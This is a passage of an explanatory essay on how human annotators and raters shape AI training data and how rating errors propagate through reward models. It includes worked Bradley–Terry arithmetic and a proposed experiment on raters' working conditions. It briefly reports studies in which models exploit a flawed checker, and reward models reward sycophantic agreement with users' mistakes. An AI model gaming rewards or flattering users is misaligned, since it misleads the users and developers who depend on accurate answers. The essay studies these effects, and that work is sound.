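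One annotator labelled grass beside roads to help train self-driving cars. The client rejected the work because it didn't separate dry grass from gravel, a distinction the guidelines hadn't mentioned. The two were hard to tell apart in some of the images, which came from every season. The annotator also argued that the distinction sometimes made no difference. A self-driving car keeps at least 30 centimetres from any object it detects, so if there is a fence in front of the grass, the car will never reach it. His argument failed, and others took it for laziness.

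The client may have had a reason that the annotator didn't know about, such as a second use for the labels. If so, a short explanation would have helped him with the next doubtful image. Many annotators don't get one. In *Human Touch*, Mehrotra describes meeting Sunita Kumari, who had worked for the labelling company iMerit in Ranchi for nine years and led a team. She said she didn't know what the work was for, because nobody had told her.

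Annotators also develop methods that aren't in any manual. One told Wang and colleagues that he looked through a whole folder of images before labelling the first, then worked across each image from one side to the other, because he made fewer mistakes that way. Another spent two weeks working out the keyboard shortcuts in his company's software, which made him much faster. Some checkers knew that one tool shifted the boxes drawn around objects just before it crashed, so they could look for errors that an automatic check would miss.

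People pass on such tips in training sessions before a project, but companies sometimes skip the sessions to impress a client with their speed. Newcomers then learn by sitting next to someone experienced. Annotators also set up WhatsApp groups, although most of their companies ban personal messaging apps for work. The ban may protect confidential data, but it also gives people a reason to hide how they solved a problem.

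Much of this knowledge leaves with the annotators, who typically stay for 12 to 18 months. One said that companies preferred new graduates because they were cheaper. BehanBox's *India's AI Boom Runs On Women's Unpaid Care And Cognitive Labour* describes a woman in Hyderabad who had labelled maps for so long that she could find her way around parts of London from memory. Her knowledge after several years went beyond the "low levels of expertise" that NITI Aayog, the Indian government's think tank, believes data work needs, although that description may fit someone's first day in the job.

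Most of the practitioners Wang and colleagues interviewed knew little about who labelled their data or how. Only two of the 12 thought contact with annotators was unnecessary. One regularly told annotators how their work had improved the model, which at least gave them some idea of its purpose.

These findings come mainly from people who labelled images for self-driving cars. Raters who compare chatbot answers may get more or less explanation than these labellers did. The interviews took place by video during the pandemic, so the researchers couldn't watch anyone work.

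Labels can also differ because of who the annotators are. *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, a 2025 study of computer vision, looks at labels for demographic categories, clothing and the like. It argues that workers' social position shapes the data in ways that go beyond right and wrong answers, even though clients expect workers to be quick and objective. For example, one annotator might label a woman's headscarf as religious dress and another as protection from the sun. If the image doesn't show why she is wearing it, both are drawing on what headscarves usually mean where they live.

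### Local knowledge in safety ratings

An experienced rater may know from rejected work that the client counts advice on safer injecting as help with drug use, even when the guideline doesn't say whether it does. Like the rule about dry grass, this is knowledge about the client that the client could write down.

Knowledge of a language is hard for a foreign client to supply. The Hindi sentence "main tujhe dekh lunga" literally means "I will see you", but people normally say it as a threat, roughly "I'll get you for this". If a user asks a chatbot to put it in a message to a neighbour, a rater who relies on a literal translation will miss the threat.

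Other questions are harmless in one country and dangerous in another. For example, a pregnant woman's husband might ask which clinic in Jaipur will tell him whether the baby is a boy. In Britain this would be an ordinary question about a scan, but in India it is a crime for a clinic to tell parents the sex of a foetus, because some families abort girls. A British rater who didn't know this might well prefer the answer that lists the most clinics.

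Google has asked people who rate Gemini's answers to judge the parts they understand, even when they have no expertise in the subject, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. That can work for astrophysics, because most people can tell when they don't follow the physics. It is less safe for local meaning, because "I will see you" looks clear to someone who doesn't know that it is a threat.

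Hiring raters in India does not guarantee that they have the knowledge a task needs. A Hindi speaker in Noida may not recognise an insult in Malayalam, or one that people use only against a particular caste. A record that gives the rater's country but not their languages would not show this gap.

### Health answers rated by Karya's workers

One recent project deliberately paid for local knowledge. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models answer health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The researchers worked with Karya, an Indian organisation that offers paid digital work to people with few other opportunities. Five health organisations suggested topics, and native speakers wrote 810 questions. One question was whether papaya leaves help with dengue, and another was how to control diabetes without tablets.

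Twenty-three native speakers, 12 of whom had also worked on the questions, then evaluated three models' answers for ₹20 per evaluation. They judged whether each answer was clear, helpful, accurate and complete, and recorded a voice note to explain each rating. They also compared answers in pairs and explained their choices aloud. The researchers didn't define a good answer in the instructions for these comparisons because they wanted the raters' own preferences.

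Whether ₹20 is good pay for an evaluation depends on how long it takes. At five minutes each, the work pays ₹240 an hour, several times what the annotators at Anolytics earn. A rater who took 20 minutes to read the answer, think about it and record the explanations would earn ₹60 an hour, about the same as the annotators.

The voice notes record raters' reasons, which a click on Response A leaves out. If a rater preferred an answer because it told a young woman how to see a doctor without her mother finding out, the developer could hear that. Hamna and colleagues found that workers gave more critical and balanced feedback once they understood from training that they were the evaluators and that nobody was evaluating them.

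The raters' scores correlated only weakly with those of two AI judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, at about 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The two AI judges' scores correlated with each other at about 0.40. The researchers say the human raters penalised missing information, subtle mistakes and poor language that the AI judges overlooked, and conclude that the AI judges couldn't replace the human raters.

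The correlation alone is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Random errors by the raters would also have lowered it, and so would the AI judges' scores, which were almost all close to full marks and left little variation to compare. The researchers deliberately didn't write reference answers, so they had no standard for deciding who was right when the raters and the AI judges disagreed. Both AI judges are also far behind the best models of late 2026.

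The raters found accuracy hard to judge. A Malayalam speaker can tell whether an answer makes sense to her neighbours without knowing whether papaya leaves do anything for dengue. Knowing the language wasn't always enough for translation either. The researchers list "how to take the shadow pill", a question from an existing chatbot's logs, among those that non-experts struggled to translate. It probably refers to Chhaya, a contraceptive pill whose name is the Hindi word for shadow. Hamna and colleagues recommend a separate set of criteria for experts to judge accuracy and safety.

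### The case for uniform rules

Even in this project, Hamna and colleagues write, comprehensive guidelines with examples were essential for consistent ratings. A client that trains a model on thousands of ratings has good reason to insist on such guidelines. If one office counts advice on safer injecting as help with drug use and another doesn't, the model will learn from contradictory labels.

The *Aggression-annotated Corpus of Hindi-English Code-mixed Data* (2018) describes a test in which four annotators labelled about 500 examples of text that mixed the two languages. The researchers had left most of the detailed categories undefined because these seemed self-explanatory, but the annotators interpreted them differently and agreement was poor. The researchers then wrote stricter definitions and let annotators choose more than one category. In later tests, agreement reached about 72% on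 the main label and 57% on the ten detailed categories. Because the researchers made both changes together, the stricter definitions may not explain all of the improvement.

People can read the same written rules differently. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Under the same guidelines, agreement ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference was mainly due to who was on the team. A client that saw only the 0.753 batch would probably have thought the guidelines were excellent.

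Higher agreement is not always an improvement. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) points out that it can mean annotators make fewer arbitrary choices or that meaningful differences between them have disappeared. A strict rule on safer injecting would remove both kinds of disagreement, which suits a client that wants raters to apply its policy but not one that wants the raters' own views.

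Once the guidelines list the Hindi sentence for "I will see you" as a threat, every rater can mark it correctly, including those who don't speak Hindi. But the rule depends on someone who knows the phrase telling the client first, and the annotators whom Wang and colleagues interviewed had no direct way to contact the people who used their data.

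## How rating errors reach the trained model, and how the effect could be tested

Careless clicks, biases that raters share and skipped items affect a reward model in different ways, and simple arithmetic shows how large each effect could be. The inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured the real values among commercial raters.

### From choices to rewards

Developers usually fit reward models with a formula from 1952 called the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response has a score and that the chance that a rater chooses one response over another depends only on the gap between their scores. If Response A scores *d* more than Response B, the chance that a rater chooses A is 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ). A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

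Developers fit the reward model to the raters' choices. If a share *p* of the labels favour A, the fitted gap is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so an 80% share gives ln 4, or 1.39. Developers rarely have enough labels on one pair to measure this share directly, so the reward model in effect estimates it from many similar pairs.

The language model then learns to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, if training balanced the score and the penalty ideally, the odds of writing A instead of B would be the original odds multiplied by *e* to the power *d*/*λ*, where *λ* is the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is weak, a small gap in scores can greatly change what the model writes.

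### Careless clicking

If 80% of raters who read both answers to the injection question prefer A, but 40% of the labels are random choices by people who read neither, A receives 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68% of the labels. The fitted gap then falls from 1.39 to 0.75.

A still scores higher. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the original gap would multiply the odds of A by about a million, and the smaller gap would multiply them by about 1,900. A model that started out equally likely to write either answer would almost always write A in both cases.

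Careless clicking distorts strong preferences more than weak ones. If 40% of labels are coin flips, at least 20% will favour the worse response, however bad it is, so the fitted gap between two responses cannot exceed 1.39. A dangerous answer that nobody would choose after reading it is then scored less than twice as far below the better response as an answer that 80% of careful raters consider slightly worse.

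This can even reverse a comparison between two types of answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that when the penalty is strong, training favours whichever type has the higher average score, and that a few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones. For example, a user says something false, and raters compare one answer that agrees with ten that correct the mistake. Nine of the corrections are clumsy, and 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer to each of them. Only 1% prefer it to the tenth, which is clear and kind. The agreeing answer therefore scores 0.09 less than the corrections do on average.

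If 40% of the labels are coin flips, the 60% becomes 56% and the 1% becomes about 21%. The agreeing answer now scores 0.08 more than the corrections on average, although no rater has become more sympathetic to it. Random rating errors therefore don't always have a neutral effect on the model, though with a weak penalty the good correction would still win because it has the highest score.

### A leaning that raters share

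Suppose careful raters are evenly split between A and B. A vendor raises its targets, and 20% of the labels now come from raters who are rushing. These raters are 15 percentage points more likely than careful raters to choose A because it is shorter. A's share of all labels rises by 0.2 × 15, or three percentage points, to 53%.

The fitted gap rises from 0 to 0.12. With a penalty strength of 0.1, that multiplies the odds of A by about 3.3, so a model that was equally likely to write either answer would write A about 77% of the time. A three-point change in the labels would thus change the model's behaviour by 27 points. With a penalty strength of 1, the model would write A only 53% of the time, matching the labels. Real training also stops short of the ideal balance, so the actual multiplier may differ from 3.3. The same calculation would apply if strained raters came to prefer comforting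 answers.

Corrections for careless clicking can make a shared leaning worse. Choosing at random on 40% of labels has the same effect as reversing 20% of them. A developer who knows this can subtract 20 points from the observed share and divide by 0.6, which turns 68% back into 80%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of this correction for direct preference optimisation, and notes that it fails when half the labels are reversed, because there is nothing left to learn from. Applying the same correction to the 53% in the example of the rushed raters would give 55%, which is further from the true 50%.

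### Skipping ambiguous items

Skipping can distort the training data even if every label is correct. If 200 of 1,000 response pairs are ambiguous, and raters skip 60% of those and none of the others, 80 of the remaining 880 pairs are ambiguous, so the ambiguous share falls from 20% to 9%.

The developer could count each remaining ambiguous pair two and a half times to restore the balance. That works only if the 80 remaining pairs resemble the 120 skipped pairs, which is unlikely if raters skipped the slowest and most doubtful ones.

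But some skipping may help. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, replaced up to 30% of the pairs in a training set with pairs whose two responses had equal scores. They compared direct preference optimisation with a method designed to recognise ties. As the share of added ties rose from zero to 30%, the new method's advantage grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. Forcing a choice between equally good responses therefore seems to harm ordinary training. Skipping a true tie helps the developer, but skipping a difficult question about drug slang leaves a gap that another rater could have filled. A skip button with a short list of reasons would help the developer tell these cases apart.

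### Why 1,000 raters may count as 48

Raters who share an office, a team leader or a chat group may make similar mistakes. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, which is 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ* for groups of *n* people. The correlation *ρ* measures how much more alike people in the same group are than people in different groups.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through an example with 1,000 raters in groups of 200, a correlation of 0.1 and one label from each rater. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 1,000 labels carry as much information as labels from about 48 independent raters (1,000 / 20.9). The 0.1 is illustrative, since nobody has measured this correlation among people who rate model answers.

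With 1,000 independent raters, a 50% share has a margin of error of about three percentage points. With the equivalent of 48 independent raters, the margin is about 14 points, so the company would probably not notice a three-point lean.

Dividing the same 1,000 raters into 50 groups of 20 would make them worth about 345 independent raters, because each office's peculiarities would affect fewer of the ratings. This wouldn't help if the client caused all the groups to lean the same way, for example by setting the same short time limit for every vendor.

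### Experiments with random errors

Experiments mostly confirm that models can tolerate many random errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, such as those from programs that check maths answers, and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than how common they are. In one study, a model's score on a maths test rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even though the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. But a different model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong.

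Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, directly tested the effect of errors in preference labels, using a large reward model in place of human raters. They added random errors that made 33.6% of 300,000 labels differ from the large model's true preference. Smaller reward models trained on these labels still improved as the number of labels grew, following much the same curve as models trained on labels without the added errors.

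These errors were relatively harmless because they fell mostly on close pairs, where a wrong choice makes little difference. The curve also shows that extra labels quickly become less useful. The improvement follows the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels, which rises by only about 40% between 600 and 300,000 labels.

The effect of rating errors depends on the training method too. Cho and colleagues reversed between 5% and 30% of the labels and trained a small model with six methods designed to cope with errors. They compared each resulting model with one trained on the original labels with ordinary direct preference optimisation. With 30% reversed, the best method won 62% of the comparisons and the worst won 27%. The test had only 80 questions, so small differences between methods mean little, but the gap between best and worst is large. In *When Human Preferences Flip*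 (2025), ordinary direct preference optimisation also got worse quickly as the share of reversed labels rose.

Cho and colleagues' own method performed best in their test. During training, it compares each label with the model's current preference. If they strongly disagree, the method treats the label as reversed and trains the model in the opposite direction. This works well for scattered mistakes. But if most raters share a leaning, the model will learn it, and the method may then treat careful raters' labels as reversed. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when the model and its starting version share systematic errors.

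The most reassuring result for safety comes from *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which replaced some of a reward model's training labels with random ones. The model's average accuracy on a standard benchmark was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% with a quarter replaced and 75.7% with half replaced. On the benchmark's safety questions, accuracy was still 87.8% with half of the labels replaced. The paper suggests that safety preferences give a clearer signal. That is probably true of requests for bomb instructions, but even careful raters disagree on the injection question.

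### Errors on the hardest items

Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly across items. If 10% of the labels on every item are wrong, most labels on each item are still right. But the overall error rate is also 10% if raters are wrong 70% of the time on the hardest tenth of items and about 3% of the time on the rest. A reward model would then learn the wrong answer to the hardest questions. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that training follows the wrong labels wherever they dominate.

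They also estimated how many labels are wrong in public datasets. The figures for three datasets with human labels were 4%, 39% and 48%. These are unreliable as error rates for raters because the software flags labels that don't fit the pattern of the rest, which can include unusual but sincere opinions. The researchers also judged responses one at a time, not in pairs, so a good response that lost to a better one might count as wrongly labelled.

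*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) compared random and concentrated errors in the same dataset. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps almost eliminated the reward model's ability to separate good responses from bad ones, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less harm.

Wu's result may exaggerate the danger from tired raters, because Wu reversed every rating in the group. A rater who can't decide between two close answers will probably guess, and be right about half the time. In the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, the errors also fell mainly on close pairs, but they were random and training still worked. Concentrated errors seem most dangerous when something pushes raters towards the wrong answer, such as a misunderstood guideline or a wish to match the checker.

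Wu also reversed labels at random. Reversing 16% of them halved the average gap between the scores a small reward model gave to good and bad responses. A larger model needed 33% reversed for the same effect. With 10% reversed, the small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu sees this as a warning that the usual accuracy test misses the damage.

A less worrying explanation is that accuracy holds up because the reward model still ranks most pairs correctly. For a pair on which 95% of people agree, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that reversing 16% of labels will roughly halve the score gap, from 2.94 to about 1.4, without changing which response scores higher.

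Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, even though the scores the model gave its picks kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. But the model's accuracy had also fallen to chance, so the usual accuracy test would have been enough to detect the problem.

More surprisingly, as the labels became more random, the reward model's scores depended more on the length of the text, with the correlation rising from 0.16 to 0.39. When the labels contained little information, the reward model relied on this simple feature instead of scoring at random. This is another way careless clicking could push a model in a particular direction.

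### Leanings that training amplifies

In one of the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, an automatic checker made an extreme systematic error by wrongly rewarding answers that contained the word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker worked properly. Human raters' leanings are weaker, but a model can exploit them too, because it can easily make its answers shorter, warmer or more agreeable.

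Shapira and colleagues tested this using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the kept reply more likely to agree with the user's mistake on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less likely to on the other prompts.

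This is good evidence that selection amplifies whatever leaning the reward model has, but it doesn't show where the leaning came from. Raters may like supportive answers or share the user's mistaken belief, even when their working conditions are excellent.

### Whether AI feedback avoids the problem

AI judges have no unpaid waiting time to make up for. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports training on feedback from explicit rules or other models, which could avoid human raters' biases.

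However, AI judges have biases of their own. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used a Gemma model, guided by Claude's constitution, to choose between responses. A reward model fitted to those choices still rewarded sycophancy, even though the constitution discourages it. Gemma may have picked up this bias from earlier training on human ratings, but the experiment can't confirm that.

The researchers describe two partial defences, which would also work with human labels. Their reward model scores responses only on a list of named behaviours, which makes it harder for other biases to affect the scores. They can also prevent it from giving extra reward for behaviour that the developer considers bad. This suits sycophancy, which is undesirable. It wouldn't settle the injection question, because caution and practical help are both desirable and the labels would still determine the balance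 between them.

Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading AI judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones. If the design effect formula applies, that implies a correlation of about 0.44 between judges, much higher than the 0.1 in the example with human raters. Software bugs can also corrupt AI labels. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a popular dataset with AI labels. People found the bug only by inspecting the data months after release, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

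*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) proposes that developers use human ratings to correct an AI judge. In a simplified version, the judge compares the two responses in each of 100,000 pairs, one a bare refusal and the other an answer that gives safety advice, and prefers the refusal 60% of the time. The developer has people rate 1,000 of the pairs, and they prefer the refusal 53% of the time, so the developer lowers the judge's figure by seven points.

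If those raters would have chosen the refusal only 50% of the time without time pressure, the correction has removed most of the judge's ten-point error. But it has also applied the raters' three-point leaning towards refusal to all 100,000 pairs, although they saw only 1% of them. A developer that uses human ratings this way needs far fewer of them, so it can afford to collect them under much better conditions.

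### How to test the effect of working conditions

*Annotation Sensitivity* is a useful precedent. The researchers randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task labelling the same 3,000 tweets, then trained separate models on the labels from each version. The share of labels marking hate speech ranged from 26.8%, when the questions about hate speech and offensive language were on one screen, to 33.5%, when people answered the hate speech question for every tweet before moving on to offensive language.

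The trained models differed less than the labels did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the majority labels for hate speech from any two versions agreed at 0.48 to 0.60, while the models' predictions agreed at 0.75 to 0.84. Training apparently averaged out some of the differences. But each group labelled a different version, so *Annotation Sensitivity* can't show how much of the difference between models came simply from having different people label the tweets.

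A similar experiment could test working conditions. A platform would pay a random half of its raters their normal hourly rate while they wait for tasks. Within each half, it would randomly give half of the raters a longer time limit. Everyone would rate pairs from the same pool for several weeks, because frustration over unpaid waiting may not show up in a single session. Another group could receive the same extra money as higher pay per rating, which would help separate the effect of paid waiting from the effect of income.

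Each rater would see some pairs twice, several days apart, without being told. The second time, the two responses would swap sides. Someone who always clicks on the left would contradict themselves on every repeat, instead of looking perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend including equivalent items worded differently, which would show whether a rater is reacting to the phrasing.

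Asking raters to explain their choices afterwards is a weaker check. Wu had 50 people choose between AI responses, then sometimes presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the swaps, and many gave reasons for preferring the response they had rejected. A plausible explanation therefore isn't good evidence that a rater thought carefully, though the original choices may have been sensible.

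#### How many raters the test needs

Assume that raters repeat their choice 80% of the time under good conditions and 75% under bad ones. A standard test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs this many repeats in each group:

7.85 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

That figure holds only if every repeat is independent. If each rater does 20 repeats and the correlation between one person's results is 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, and each group needs about 158 raters. With 40 repeats per person, each group would still need about 134. The table shows the same calculation for two smaller changes.

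| Change to detect | Independent observations per group | Raters per group, with 20 observations each |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency falls from 80% to 75% | 1,090 | 158 |
| Self-consistency falls from 80% to 78% | 6,500 | 940 |
| Choice of the shorter response rises from 50% to 53% | 4,350 | 630 |

The last row matters because raters who share a leaning can still be perfectly consistent, so the researchers would also need to compare which responses the groups choose. They could use every rating for this comparison, but even 400 ratings per person would only reduce the number of raters needed to about 445 per group. The number could fall further if each rater worked under both sets of conditions in random order, though resentment or tiredness from the first period might carry over into the second.

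If the study measured only self-consistency, about 316 raters could be enough to test both paid waiting and longer time limits, since every rater would count towards both comparisons. This assumes that the benefit of a longer limit doesn't depend on whether waiting is paid. The researchers should also record how often raters skip items, because a group could become more consistent just by skipping the hard ones.

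#### Training a model on each group's labels

The researchers would then train a reward model on each group's labels, using the same starting model, prompts and number of labels. They should also split each group in half at random and train a model on each half. If the halves of one group produce models as different as those from two separate groups, working conditions haven't had a detectable effect.

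The researchers could test the reward models on a separate set of borderline pairs judged by experts with no time limit, since testing only on obvious cases would miss much of what matters. They could also check whether one reward model gives higher scores to short answers, bare refusals or comforting language. They could then use each reward model to choose among new responses, and ask people who don't know which model made each choice to compare the chosen responses.

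Even if a test finds an effect, paying raters for waiting time might not be the cheapest way to improve a model. If all inconsistency comes from random guesses, a fall in self-consistency from 80% to 75% means that the share of guesses has risen from about 23% to 29%. For a pair on which 80% of careful raters agree, this rise reduces the fitted gap from 1.01 to 0.91. For closely matched pairs, a company could make up the lost information by buying about 20% more labels.

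Paying raters for waiting time could cost more than that. If a quarter of their working time is unpaid, paying for it at the normal rate adds a third to the wage bill. A company that cared only about random errors would therefore do better to buy extra labels and leave the waiting unpaid. But if unpaid waiting makes raters favour shorter answers, the extra labels will have the same bias.
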